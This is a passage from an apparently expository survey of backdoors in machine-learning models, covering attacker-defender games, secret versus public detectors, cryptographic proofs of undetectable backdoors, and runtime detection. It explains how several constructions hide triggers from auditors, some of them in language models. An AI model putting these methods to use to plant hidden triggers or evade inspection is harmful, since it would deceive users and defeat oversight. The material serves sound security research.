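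To test this, Lukas and Kerschbaum built a repair method and a detector that need only a small set of trusted images. The repair changes the model's internal representation of images as much as possible while keeping its answers on the trusted images correct. The detector compares how strongly the suspect model and its repaired version react to changes in the input. They tried both on six published poisoning attacks, including the two disguised ones that Qi and colleagues used against SPECTRE. Trusted data equal to 1% of CIFAR-10 or 2.5% of ImageNet was enough to mitigate all the attacks, and the model's accuracy fell by at most 2%.

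The defenders had the last move in that experiment too, since the six attacks were older than the defenses. The trade-off is more likely to last than the particular results, though it varies with scale. Lukas and Kerschbaum found that attacks on large models and datasets were easier to detect but also more robust. They also showed that attackers who set the weights themselves can largely avoid the trade-off by confining the backdoor to a small part of the model, where it is both robust and hard to detect.

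In *Strategic safeguarding*, Kallas, Le Roux and colleagues (2024) calculated how an attacker should handle such a trade-off when the defender is also choosing a strategy. In their simultaneous game, the attacker adds a faint pattern to some training images of the digit 3 without changing the labels. Later, the attacker adds the same pattern to other digits to try to make the model read them as 3s. The defender estimates the pattern and subtracts it from every incoming image. The estimate improves as the attacker poisons more images or makes the pattern stronger. The attacker chooses how strong to make the pattern, and the defender chooses how strongly to subtract it. The attacker's payoff is the attack success rate, or zero if the defense leaves the model's accuracy at 90% or less, because the defender would then refuse to use it. Kallas and colleagues trained a network for each combination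 of choices and used linear programming to find the equilibria.

Neither side did best by using its full power. When the attacker had poisoned half of the 3s, their equilibrium strategy was to use a pattern of only 1% to 2% strength about 91% of the time and a stronger one otherwise. The defender subtracted the pattern at 5% strength in 72% of cases and at the maximum strength of 50% in 27%. At this equilibrium, the model classified 11.5% of triggered images as 3s, compared with 10.6% of untriggered images, so hiding the backdoor from this defender had nearly disabled it.

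However, the setup favored the defender because the simulation provided a usable estimate of the trigger, which few real defenders would have. In a version where the attacker also chose how many images to poison, the attack success rate rose only from 11.6% to 12.0% when the defender assumed the wrong type of pattern, but the two patterns were fairly similar.

The zero-sum payoff also produces odd results. When the attacker had poisoned only 5% of the 3s, the defender's equilibrium strategy was to filter at full strength, which cut accuracy to 81%. Under this payoff, that outcome is a total failure for the attacker and therefore a success for the defender, even though the defender has no usable model. Kallas and colleagues acknowledge that both sides can lose at once, and they leave a bi-matrix game, which gives each player a separate table of payoffs, for later work.

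*Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2026) has a simple version in which attack and defense each have a cost. In federated learning, many devices train a shared model on their own data and send updates to a central server, so an attacker who controls some of the devices can poison the model. An equilibrium can't combine a costly defense with no attacks, because the defender would save money by dropping the defense. But if attacking is profitable only when there is no defense, dropping it makes attacking profitable again. The equilibrium is then mixed, with each side acting only some of the time. For example, suppose an attack costs 4 and earns 10 without a defense and 2 with one, while the defense costs 2 and prevents 8 in losses. The defender should defend 75% of the time, which reduces the attacker's average profit to zero, and the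 attacker should attack 25% of the time. The attack rate equals the cost of defense divided by the loss it prevents, so a cheaper defense makes attacks rarer.

A defense can also weaken attacks without identifying the attackers. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes a server that gives an update less weight the more poisoned it looks. An attacker's influence, the strength of the poison times the weight of the update, peaks well below full strength. Attackers therefore do best with a weaker attack. In the experiments, attack success stayed low even when 30% of participants were malicious. The equilibrium is approximate because the analysis simplifies the formula for the weights.

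The attacker may also face a penalty if caught. *Hardware Trojan Detection Game* (Saad, Sanjab and colleagues, 2017) models a chip maker who can insert one of several kinds of sabotage into a circuit, and a buyer who can test for only some of them. This is the two-detector example with more options and a fine if a test finds the sabotage. Suppose there are ten equally damaging kinds of sabotage and the buyer can test for only one, chosen at random. The sabotage gets through nine times in ten, so the fine must be at least nine times the damage to make sabotage unprofitable. If the buyer can test for five, a fine equal to the damage is enough. A company that sells models under its own name could face a penalty of this kind, but someone who poisons web pages anonymously probably would not.

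### Who moves last with a real model?

Who moves last depends on how the backdoor got in. An attacker who poisons web pages has to commit to an attack before the developer filters the data, trains the model and tests it. A vendor who releases weights for download commits to those weights on the day of release. A company that runs its model on its own servers doesn't have to commit to any weights, because it could show an auditor one set and serve another. An insider who can edit the weights after the audit moves last.

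Released weights are the most favorable case for defenders. Anyone who keeps a copy can test it again whenever a new detector appears, and the backdoor can't change in response. Suppose ten detectors appear over the years, each with a 20% chance of catching the backdoor. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one catches it is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. But if each detector also wrongly flags 1% of clean models, about 10% of clean models will fail at least one test.

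The 89% depends on the detectors being independent, but they often look for the same by-products. Suppose half of all attackers know how to remove a by-product that all ten detectors rely on, so every detector misses their backdoors, while each detector independently catches 40% of the other attackers' backdoors. Each detector still catches 20% of all backdoors on average, but all ten together catch just under 50%. More detectors of the same kind can't raise that above 50%, so adding one that relies on something else helps more than adding several that look for the same by-product.

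Detectors that the attacker could use before releasing the model don't count either. An attacker who trains against a copy of a detector can evade it, as the zeros in *Game of Trojans* show. If seven of the ten detectors were public before the release and the attacker evaded them all, only three tests remain, and they catch the backdoor 49% of the time. Even without a copy, an attacker who can submit models to a public scanner and see the verdicts can keep changing the model until it passes.

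Detection may also come too late. If a new detector arrives each year, the chance of catching the backdoor is 20% in the first year and 49% after three. An attacker who needs to use the trigger only once can do so before the backdoor is detected, and by then other developers may have built products on the model. Catching the backdoor afterward still protects future users and could lead to a penalty for whoever planted it, but it doesn't undo the first harm. The attacker also chooses when to send the triggered input, although this late move gives the defender something new to inspect.

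Finally, the attacker may have more than one try. Suppose the defender catches each submitted model with the full 89% probability, and someone uploads 20 backdoored models under different names. If the results are independent, there is a 90% chance that at least one gets through. The detection rate for one model is therefore a poor guide to the defender's odds against a whole campaign, unless the attacker loses something with each failed attempt. Poisoners can also try again with each new generation of models, using whatever they have learned about the detectors that caught their earlier attempts.

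### Should defenders keep their detectors secret?

Defenders could keep their detectors secret so that attackers can't train against them, but cryptographers have long distrusted relying on secret methods. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch cryptographer, wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands, and the modern form of his principle is that only the key should be secret. Someone can leak or reconstruct a method, and replacing it takes much more work than changing a key. A secret detector also gets less outside testing, so its owner may believe it works when an ordinary backdoor would get past it.

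A defender can follow the principle by choosing a detector at random, publishing every detector and the odds of using each one, and hiding only the draw. Von Neumann's theorem implies that publishing the odds does not hurt the defender in a zero-sum game with finitely many options. In the two-detector example, an attacker who knows everything except the result of the coin toss still loses half the time.

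*Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2019), which introduced MNTD, applies this idea in a version called MNTD-robust. The paper considers an attacker who knows all of the detector's parameters. MNTD-robust sets the classifier's parameters at random and never trains them, using the sample models only to tune the inputs that the detector sends. The defender can draw new random parameters for each task. An attacker who knows the whole method still doesn't know which classifier the defender will use, so the best they can do is draw their own random parameters and train against those.

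That may be enough for the attacker. Randomizing helps only if a backdoor that evades one randomly drawn detector is likely to be caught by another, and detectors built the same way may miss the same backdoors. Sahabandu, Rajabi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which backdoored models evaded detectors based on random inputs every time, without having been tuned to a particular draw. This matches the case in the example where every available detector misses the backdoor, so hiding the choice of detector gains the defender nothing.

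Repeated attempts also weaken a random choice of detector. If the defender tosses the coin once and keeps using the same detector, an attacker whose first backdoor fails learns which detector it is, and the other backdoor is certain to pass. If the defender tosses the coin again for each submission, the attacker learns nothing from a failure but still has a 75% chance of getting through in two tries. Tossing again is better than tossing once, and running both detectors is better still. A defender who can't run both can limit how often one party may submit, report verdicts late or in batches, and examine everything else from the source of a failed submission.

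It also helps the defender to pick the random numbers after receiving the model, because numbers picked earlier could leak to the attacker. If the weights are released, the defender can keep drawing new numbers for as long as someone has a copy, and can add detectors that didn't exist when the attacker made the model.

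## What do the proofs of undetectable backdoors establish?

Retesting a saved copy of a model every year helps only if some future detector can catch the backdoor. Cryptographers have built backdoors and proved that no efficient static detector, present or future, can catch them, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as they look. These backdoors resemble the third one in the two-detector game, which both detectors miss, but they evade even a detector whose designer knows exactly how the attack works.

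Each proof compares backdoored models with a particular class of clean models and assumes particular powers for the attacker and the defender. The results differ mainly in these conditions, some of which are far from the situation of someone who downloads a model today.

### What "undetectable" means

Suppose a referee tosses a fair coin and hands the defender either a clean model or a backdoored one. The defender knows the attacker's method but not the attacker's secret, and has to guess which model it is. The defender's advantage is

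$$\text{Adv}=\big|\Pr[\text{flag}\mid\text{backdoored}]-\Pr[\text{flag}\mid\text{clean}]\big|,$$

the gap between the true positive rate and the false positive rate. A perfect detector has an advantage of 1, and a detector that ignores the model has an advantage of 0.

Backdoored and clean models are statistically indistinguishable if every possible test has only a tiny advantage, however long it takes to run. The largest advantage any test can reach is the total variation distance between the two sources of models. The models are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient test has only a tiny advantage, although a slow test might succeed. Encryption usually gives only computational protection, because someone with enough time to try every key, which nobody has in practice, could tell an encrypted message from random noise.

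Both definitions compare the processes that produce models, not individual models, because the same weights could in principle come from either process. A proof therefore needs a precise description of how clean models are produced, called its reference class.

The proofs show that the advantage is "tiny" in the sense that it shrinks toward zero as models grow. In the strongest results, it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in the model's size. Other results show only that it shrinks, or that it shrinks slowly, so we may learn little from them about a network of a given size.

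### A signature check inside the model

The first formal results come from Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company returns an accurate model, then secretly sells customers a service that changes a few digits of their loan applications so that the bank always approves them.

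Their first construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and nobody without the secret key can forge one. The attacker adds a signature checker that runs alongside the original classifier and treats one part of every input as a message and the rest as its signature. For almost every input, the signature is invalid and the original classifier answers. When the signature is valid, the checker overrides the classifier with the attacker's chosen answer. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker replaces a small part of an input, such as the last digits of the loan amount, with a valid signature of the rest.

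A defender with black-box access can detect the backdoor only by forging a valid signature and submitting an input that contains it. Secure signatures exist as long as one-way functions do. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography depends on them. The construction works for any classifier, and no efficient test can expose it, even if the defender can also query the original model.

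A white-box defender can look for the checker in the weights, and Goldwasser and colleagues made no effort to hide it. Static detection can therefore succeed, but finding the checker provably doesn't let the defender recover the trigger. Watching the attacker use the backdoor doesn't help either, because each signature is valid for only one message. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026), Andis Draguns and colleagues built backdoors into transformer language models in 2024 that no efficient algorithm can trigger without the secret, even given the weights, though the construction does not fully hide the backdoor's presence.

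Retraining may not remove the signature backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can rewrite a network so that gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves it unchanged. The rewrite adds one layer and increases the network's size proportionally. A buyer who tried to retrain such a network would see no change, which would itself be suspicious.

### A secret in the random numbers

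Their second construction hides the backdoor from a defender who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a learning method called random Fourier features. The network has one hidden layer, whose weights are random and never trained, and it classifies an input x by computing

$$h(x)=\operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\Big).$$

Each $g_i$ is a list of random Gaussian numbers, $\langle g_i,x\rangle$ is its inner product with the input $x$, and each $b_i$ is a random shift. Only the output weights $w_i$ are learned. The attacker trains on the customer's data as the method prescribes, but draws the $g_i$ from a slightly different distribution, which has a hidden regularity along the direction of a secret vector. Adding that vector to any input shifts the number inside every cosine by almost exactly half a turn, which reverses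 the cosine's sign. The whole sum therefore changes sign, and the classification flips.

Without the secret, the $g_i$ look like ordinary Gaussian numbers. Telling the two apart is a known problem called continuous learning with errors. Earlier researchers had shown that it is as hard as finding short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Encryption meant to withstand quantum computers relies on the same kind of problem, so a detector for this backdoor would also threaten that encryption.

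The proof shows that neither Spectral Signatures nor any similar statistical test helps a defender. The attacker tampers only with the random numbers, so a certificate that the company ran the right method on the right data wouldn't help unless it also covered those numbers.

Unlike the signature version, this backdoor uses the same trigger for every input, so anyone who sees an input both with and without the trigger can subtract one from the other and obtain the secret.

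Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that, under standard assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible", but their theorems for white-box defenders cover only two kinds of network with a single hidden layer of random weights. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor of this kind would survive the training of modern networks, in which gradient descent changes the initial random weights over many steps.

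The theorems also don't cover attackers who only poison data, for example by posting poisoned web pages, because all the constructions here require the attacker to control the weights or the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues think that poisoning probably can't produce an undetectable backdoor, because defenses such as Spectral Signatures can find its traces. The disguised poison that later defeated SPECTRE weakens this argument, but it evaded only one family of defenses, which doesn't prove that poisoning can produce an undetectable backdoor.

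### Obfuscating the model

Goldwasser and colleagues noted in 2022 that obfuscation alone wasn't enough to hide the signature checker, though scrambling the model so that nobody can tell what its parts do is a natural approach. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles two programs so that no efficient test can tell which is which, provided they are the same size and always give the same output. A clean model and a backdoored one give different outputs on triggered inputs, so this guarantee doesn't cover them.

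In 2024, Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues found a way to use it. According to Eggen and colleagues, their method turns a neural network into a logic circuit, plants the backdoor with further cryptographic tools, and turns the circuit back into a network. It works on a much wider class of networks than the 2022 result, including some language models, and it works even against a defender who has the weights.

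Hiding a backdoor with this kind of obfuscation has two drawbacks, according to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026). The obfuscation is far too slow to be practical. Honest models must also contain obfuscated circuits, because otherwise the obfuscation would reveal which models are backdoored. A buyer who found an unreadable circuit inside an ordinary image classifier would have good reason to reject the classifier, even without knowing what the circuit did.

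### Backdoors in pretrained image classifiers

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) aimed to backdoor networks that people use in practice. Their attack, Sparse Backdoor, starts from an image classifier that someone else has trained honestly. It depends on the hardness of sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA), which Goldwasser and colleagues had used in their second white-box construction.

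In the version of sparse PCA that matters here, a detective receives t lists of d random numbers and must decide which of two distributions produced them:

$$\mathcal{N}(0,I_d)\qquad\text{or}\qquad\mathcal{N}(0,\,I_d+\theta vv^{\top}).$$

In the first case, all the numbers are independent Gaussian noise. In the second case, they vary slightly more along a secret direction v, by an amount θ. The direction is sparse, meaning that it involves only k of the d coordinates. Someone who knew which coordinates to check could easily detect the extra variation, but if d is 512 and k is 22, there are more than 10^38 possible sets.

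No known efficient algorithm works when k is at most about the square root of d and θ is small enough compared with $k\sqrt{(\log d)/t}$. The evidence that none exists comes from the planted clique problem, which is to detect whether a small group of members all linked to each other is hidden in a large random network. Computer scientists widely believe that no efficient algorithm can find such groups below a certain size, but this is a conjecture, like the assumptions behind encryption.

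Image classifiers often end with a few fully connected layers, in which every input feeds every output. The attacker modifies only these layers. They pick a sparse direction in the activations entering the first of them, then search for a faint image pattern that pushes the activations along that direction. They also alter some columns of weights so that the signal passes through each layer and raises the score of their chosen class.

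In each column it alters, the attacker replaces the original weights $w$ with $w+\eta+\xi s$, where $\eta$ is random Gaussian noise, $s$ is the layer's secret direction, and $\xi$ is a random multiplier. The reference class consists of models with $w+\eta$ in those columns. The backdoor works without the noise, which Choudhary and colleagues call "dither". They add it because trained weights follow no known distribution and the proof needs a clean distribution to compare with.

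Subtracting w from the altered columns leaves exactly the sparse PCA problem, with θ equal to the variance of ξ divided by the variance of the noise. An efficient detector for the backdoor could therefore solve sparse PCA, which researchers believe is intractable. Given any sparse PCA problem, one could scale its numbers, add them to the weights of a real classifier and run the detector. A verdict of "backdoored" would mean that the numbers came from the second distribution. For several layers, the proof swaps clean layers for backdoored ones one at a time and adds up the small advantage the detector could gain from each swap.

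The attack succeeded on 99.5% of triggered CIFAR-10 images with a small convolutional network, 93.5% with ResNet-18, a larger standard network, and 99.6% with a Vision Transformer. It was less reliable on a 43-class set of German traffic signs, where average success ranged from 60.8% to 75.0% and results varied widely between runs.

Choudhary and colleagues then ran three detectors on ten backdoored models and ten noisy reference models for each of nine combinations of network and dataset. The mean advantage was 0.12, which they describe as close to guessing. It may be no better than guessing, because the score is an absolute difference and chance alone pushes it above zero. With ten models of each kind, a detector that flagged each model at random with probability one third would average about 0.17.

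The detectors also performed badly on clean models. Across the nine combinations, Neural Cleanse flagged 33% of backdoored models and 34% of clean ones. FeatureRE, which searches for triggers in the model's internal features, flagged nearly every small convolutional network, backdoored or clean, and no other networks. UNICORN, which searches in both the image and the internal features, did best, flagging 31% of backdoored models and 17% of clean ones. Detectors this unreliable would probably miss many ordinary backdoors in these networks, so their failure adds little evidence beyond the proof.

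### When even unlimited computing doesn't help

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa prove undetectability without assuming that any computational problem is hard. A trigger is normally a small change to an input that causes a large change in the output. Their backdoor instead lets its owner add a secret pattern that changes every number in the input while the output stays almost the same. Many systems compare images through embeddings, lists of numbers that a model produces so that similar images get similar lists. The owner of such a backdoor could alter an image while barely changing its embedding.

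The construction places three constraints on the network and its inputs. The first layer must be a matrix A of random Gaussian numbers that compresses n inputs into a smaller number m of outputs, and it must stay fixed during training. The remaining layers must roughly preserve distances between points, and their distortion β measures how unevenly they stretch those distances. The inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range, as pixel values are.

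The attacker picks a secret list z of n random +1s and −1s, then draws each row of A from the Gaussian distribution on the condition that its inner product with z is almost zero. Az is then almost zero too, so A(x + z) is almost equal to Ax for any input x. The later layers keep the network's outputs on x and x + z close together.

The condition distorts the distribution of A slightly, since a matrix that would accept many different secrets turns up more often than one that would accept few. If N(A) is the number of secrets that A would accept, the attacker's matrices follow the density

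$$\rho_{\text{backdoored}}(A)=\rho_{\text{honest}}(A)\cdot\frac{N(A)}{\mathbb{E}[N]},$$

where $\mathbb{E}[N]$ is the average over honest matrices. The core of the proof shows that N(A) is close to its average for almost every matrix when n is much larger than m. The fraction is then close to 1, and the total variation distance is at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

It follows that many secrets z also work for honestly generated matrices, though nobody knows what they are. A backdoored model and an honest one can have the same weights and differ only in that someone knows z. Even a defender with unlimited computing power can therefore learn almost nothing from the weights about whether an attacker made them.

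The small remaining difference is easy to measure, because conditioning on z slightly lowers the sum of the squared weights. For n = 10,000 and m = 100, the sum should be about 1,000,000, with a typical random variation of about 1,400, and the backdoor lowers it by about 100. A defender who uses this sum to guess whether a single model has a backdoor will be right about 51% of the time. If a vendor planted a separate backdoor in each of 800 such models, the combined shortfall would be about twice the typical random variation in the combined sum. A defender could then start to suspect the vendor, but could not tell which models had backdoors.

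Bogdanov and colleagues also ask what the secret is worth. They define the strength of the backdoor as

$$\text{strength}=\frac{\text{smallest output gap that an efficient outsider can find between two inputs}}{\text{largest output gap between any } x \text{ and } x+z}.$$

A strength above 1 means that the owner can do something that outsiders can't. Assuming that lattice problems are hard, they prove that the strength is at least about

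$$\frac{2^{n/m}}{\sqrt{nm}\cdot\beta},$$

again ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. In the same example, this is about 10^27 divided by β. The distortion can be large, because a commonly used setting for the network's activation functions contributes a factor of up to 100 per layer, but a moderately deep network would still leave an enormous gap.

The guarantee is much weaker for the network that Bogdanov and colleagues built. They trained an embedding model on small pictures of clothing, with 784 inputs and a first layer of 256 outputs. A simple classifier using its embeddings reached about 89% accuracy, compared with at most 84% for a linear model, so the constraints still allow useful learning. But the strength formula gives about 0.02 before dividing by β, and $\sqrt{m/n}$ is 0.57, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing for this network.

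In a separate test on single layers with 100 inputs and 10 to 30 outputs, the planted secret gave an output billions of times smaller than a typical one, and hundreds of millions of times smaller than the smallest that any of three search algorithms found. But Bogdanov and colleagues made the planted output far smaller than the theorem allows. They acknowledge that backdoored and honest models are no longer statistically close at that size, though they think any test that tells them apart may be too slow to use.

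### A conjecture about trained networks

Eggen and colleagues (May 2026) start from the idea that every trained classifier already contains directions in its internal activity that separate one class from another. They add a layer just before the output, train the network normally, and find the direction that separates a source class from a target class. They then amplify the layer's weights along a sparse version of that direction and merge the layer into the output layer, so the architecture looks unchanged. Finally, they search for an image pattern that pushes inputs along the direction.

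There are measurements of how well this attack works, but no proof that it is undetectable. Across 16 pairs of classes from everyday and medical images, triggered images from the source class were classified as the target class 85% to 100% of the time. Accuracy on clean images fell by as much as 9 points for ResNet-18 and 3 for the Vision Transformer. Neural Cleanse detected none of the backdoors. Other defenses did better than the abstract suggests. In one case, capping the size of the weights cut attack success from 88% to 35% in a test that allowed accuracy to fall by at most 5 points.

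The undetectability claim is a conjecture. Eggen and colleagues say in their conclusion that they extend a formal guarantee to modern networks, but they also say that they lack a proof of white-box undetectability and don't know how strongly to amplify the weights. The 2022 proof doesn't carry over because it needs a random secret direction, whereas here the direction comes from the data and a defender could estimate it. With ten classes, there are only 45 pairs of classes to check. Eggen and colleagues reply that trained weights already vary a lot along such directions, so extra variation wouldn't prove tampering. That is plausible, but nobody has shown that a careful test would fail.

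### The constructions compared

| Construction | What the attacker controls | Models covered | What the defender has | Basis for undetectability | What the owner of the secret gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check (Goldwasser and colleagues) | The finished model | Any classifier | Inputs and outputs only | One-way functions exist | Any answer on a slightly changed input |
| Random features (Goldwasser and colleagues) | The random numbers used in training | Two kinds of network with one random hidden layer | All weights and training data | Lattice problems or sparse PCA are hard | A fixed pattern that changes an input's classification |
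| Obfuscated circuits (Kalavasis and colleagues) | The finished model | Networks that contain obfuscated circuits, including some language models | All weights | Secure obfuscation exists | Hidden behavior on inputs that carry the secret |
| Sparse Backdoor (Choudhary and colleagues) | The finished weights | Pretrained image classifiers that end in fully connected layers | All weights and the kind of data the model was trained on | Sparse PCA is hard | One pattern that sends most images to a chosen class |
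| Random first layer (Bogdanov and colleagues) | The random numbers in the first layer | Deep networks that meet the three constraints | All weights and unlimited computing | No assumption needed | Different inputs with nearly identical outputs |
| Latent direction (Eggen and colleagues) | Training and the finished weights | Normally trained image classifiers | All weights, but no clean model for comparison | Conjecture | A pattern that moves images from one class to another |

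### Would a buyer call the reference class clean?

The 2022 result for random features compares backdoored models with a convincing class of clean models, those produced by the training method the customer asked for. The comparison is also convincing for a random first layer, if the customer wants one. But few customers want that training method or a random first layer, and the class of clean models becomes less natural as the models become more realistic.

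Eggen and colleagues object that no one's training produces noisy weights like Sparse Backdoor's, so a defender might notice the noise itself. Choudhary and colleagues answer that a backdoor is defined by how a model behaves. If the original model is clean and the noisy model classifies everything the same way, a detector is wrong to flag the noisy model. A detector that catches the backdoor must therefore also flag clean models.

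This argument depends on the noisy and original models behaving alike. The proof covers inputs that the original classifies with a clear margin, and Choudhary and colleagues assume that nearly all ordinary images qualify. When they checked, the two models agreed on 97.2% to almost 100% of images. The trigger also had nearly the same effect on both, so the noise doesn't seem to create a backdoor.

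A buyer could catch the backdoor by rejecting every model with noise in its final layers, without working out which of those models have backdoors. This would exclude very few honest models, since honest vendors have no obvious reason to add this noise. Whether the buyer can recognize the noise without the original weights is an open question that the theorem doesn't address.

A buyer who has the original weights can detect the added noise by subtracting one set of weights from the other. The theorem still holds, because the defender in the proof may know the original weights and still can't tell noise alone from noise plus a backdoor. But the buyer can see that someone changed the model and can use the original instead. Comparing weights would catch Sparse Backdoor in a tampered copy of a well-known public model. It would help less if the vendor claimed to have retrained the model for a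 new purpose, since the weights would then differ anyway.

Comparing weights also exposes the signature checker and the latent-direction backdoor. It can't detect a backdoor planted in the training randomness, because there is no earlier clean model to compare against. The attacker can even reveal the random numbers afterward without exposing the backdoor.

The theorem about Sparse Backdoor also describes what happens as layers grow without limit, and the networks in the experiments seem too small for it to apply. On CIFAR-10, the noisy ResNet-18 models averaged 86.8% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, and the backdoored ones averaged 78.3%, with a standard deviation of 4.3. A defender could separate most of them by measuring accuracy, an efficient test that the proof allows. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the backdoor should disturb clean inputs less as layers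 widen. The Vision Transformers lost only 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, so measuring accuracy would help a defender much less with them.

### Is a backdoor more useful than an ordinary adversarial example?

Anyone with a classifier's weights can usually find a small change to an image that makes the model misclassify it. A planted backdoor is a serious additional threat only if it lets its owner do something that other people can't.

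Goldwasser and colleagues thought their backdoor met this standard because it needs a smaller change to the input. For an input with d numbers, a general geometric argument shows that natural adversarial examples exist at a distance of about $\sqrt{d}$, while their backdoor needs a change of only about $d^{\varepsilon}$, where ε can be any small positive number. With d = 10,000 and ε = 1/4, those distances are 100 and 10.

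Bogdanov and colleagues dispute the comparison. They report that the random-Fourier-features backdoor has a strength below 1, meaning that an efficient attacker without the secret can produce better adversarial examples than the backdoor's owner can. They credit the observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. The proof of undetectability still holds, but the backdoor gives its owner no special power. The geometric argument describes only the vulnerability that every classifier must have, and an attacker who exploits a particular network's weights can do much better.

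The measurements for the newer image attacks don't settle the matter either. Eggen and colleagues tried each trigger on both the clean model and the backdoored one. Averaged over the 16 pairs, the triggers worked 53% of the time on clean models and 93% on backdoored ones. The success rate rose from 0% to 89% in one case, but only from 96% to 100% in another. The triggers were designed for the backdoored models, so an attacker who designed triggers for the clean models might narrow the gap. Choudhary and colleagues also tested their trigger on clean models, but didn't report how well a trigger designed for those models would work.

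A backdoor can still be convenient because one pattern works on many inputs, and the attacker doesn't need access to the weights or much computation during the attack. This matters most when the model runs on a private server, where outsiders can't study it.

Undetectable backdoors also matter when a model is supposed to be robust. Suppose a training method produced classifiers with no adversarial examples. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that an undetectable backdoor for that method would yield a classifier in which every input has an adversarial example. No efficient test could tell this classifier from a robust one, and if the backdoor used signatures, only its owner could find the adversarial examples. A buyer could not then confirm a vendor's claim of robustness just by examining the model.

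### What the proofs leave open

All these theorems concern static detection. They show that an attacker with enough control can plant some undetectable backdoor in some kinds of model. They don't show that a typical backdoor is undetectable, or that an attacker can hide any behavior in any model. Of the white-box proofs, only the obfuscation result covers language models.

The proofs also don't rule out runtime detection, because the defender in the guessing game never sees a triggered input. A defender who has a single triggered loan application and the original can recover the secret of the random-features backdoor. Establishing the limits of runtime detection takes separate proofs, such as the one by Christiano and colleagues, which relies on obfuscation.

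The proofs also do not rule out removing a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues propose averaging a model's answers over many slightly noisy copies of the input, which stops any backdoor whose trigger is much smaller than the noise. But an attacker who knows the noise level can choose a larger trigger, and adding more noise to counter this makes the model less accurate.

Choudhary and colleagues tested a simpler remedy, retraining the final layers on a few hundred clean images. On a dataset of house numbers, this cut attack success against ResNet-18 from 80.4% to 3.1%. On CIFAR-10, attack success stayed above 99% for both the small convolutional network and the Vision Transformer, even after 20 passes through the images. The convolutional network's accuracy on clean images had largely recovered after the first pass, so a buyer who judged the repair by accuracy alone would have thought it had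 worked.

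## Can a defender win without detecting the backdoor in advance?

Despite the undetectability proofs, defenders can still try to detect a backdoor at runtime or mitigate it without detecting it. The theorems about both approaches are more favorable to defenders, but they assume conditions that today's large models may not meet.

### A game about one input

Christiano and colleagues model runtime detection as a game, described here with a referee who makes the random draws. The models are functions that output 0 or 1, all from one known class, such as decision trees with at most 1,000 leaves.

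1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. The referee draws the trigger x* at random from D.
3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x*, and it may disagree with f on at most a fraction ε of the inputs in D.
4. The referee tosses a fair coin and hands the defender either f with a fresh random input or f* with x*. The defender has the function's full description, can draw more inputs from D, and must accept or reject.

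The defender wins by accepting the clean pair or rejecting the backdoored one, and also wins if the backdoored function violates the rules in step 3. A defender who guesses at random wins half the time. The labels on the inputs the defender draws all come from the function it was given, so a defender given f* never sees a label from f.

The theory depends on the trigger being random. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely inputs, and each function in the class outputs 1 on exactly one input and 0 on the rest. The attacker picks a function, and the referee then draws a trigger, on which that function almost certainly outputs 0. The backdoored function has to output 1 on the trigger, so the trigger is the only input where it does. The defender can therefore reject whenever the function outputs 1 on the given input, and loses only about once in 1,024 games, when a random input happens to be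 the one where the original function outputs 1.

If the attacker sees the trigger before choosing the original lock, they can choose the lock that the trigger opens as the original and a lock with another random code as the backdoored version. Whichever version the defender receives, it has a random code and comes with a random input that almost never opens it, so the defender can only guess. The backdoor here stops the trigger from opening the lock. An attacker who chooses the trigger can do the same. A clean function and a backdoored one are just two functions that disagree on some inputs, so the defender can tell which is which only because the attacker must choose the original before seeing the trigger.

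### Predicting the answer and comparing

A defender who knew the original function's answer on the suspicious input could compare it with the answer they received. How well the defender can predict the original answer depends on how flexible the function class is. Learning theorists measure flexibility by the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. A rule that approves loans above some income cutoff has a VC dimension of 1, because no cutoff approves the poorer of two applicants and rejects the richer. A rule that adds up weighted answers to 99 yes-or-no questions and compares the total with a cutoff has a VC dimension of 100.

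Write d for the VC dimension. Christiano and colleagues prove that, with unlimited computing time, the best win rate a defender can guarantee is

$$\max\Big(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(d\varepsilon)\Big),$$

where Θ hides a constant factor. Their proof puts the constant between about 1/2 and 15. The defender can always win at least $1-15d\varepsilon$ of the time, and some attacker can hold them to $1-\tfrac12(d-1)\varepsilon$, as long as these numbers are above one half.

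The detector uses the suspect function to label a batch of random inputs, then predicts the suspicious input's label from those examples, without looking at the function's answer for that input. It repeats this with fresh batches and rejects the input if most of the predictions disagree with the function's answer. Given m − 1 examples, the prediction method, which dates from 1994, is wrong on at most a fraction d/m of random inputs.

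Larger batches make the predictions more accurate, but they are more likely to include an input that the backdoored function mislabels. Christiano and colleagues use about 1/(5ε) examples per batch, which keeps the chance of a contaminated batch at or below 20%. Because the batches are independent, contaminated ones almost never form a majority. Predictions can also be wrong when all the examples are clean, and voting doesn't remove this error because the same hard input can lead to wrong predictions from most of the batches. The random trigger limits this error, since the attacker chose the original function before the referee drew the trigger and so could not make it a hard input.

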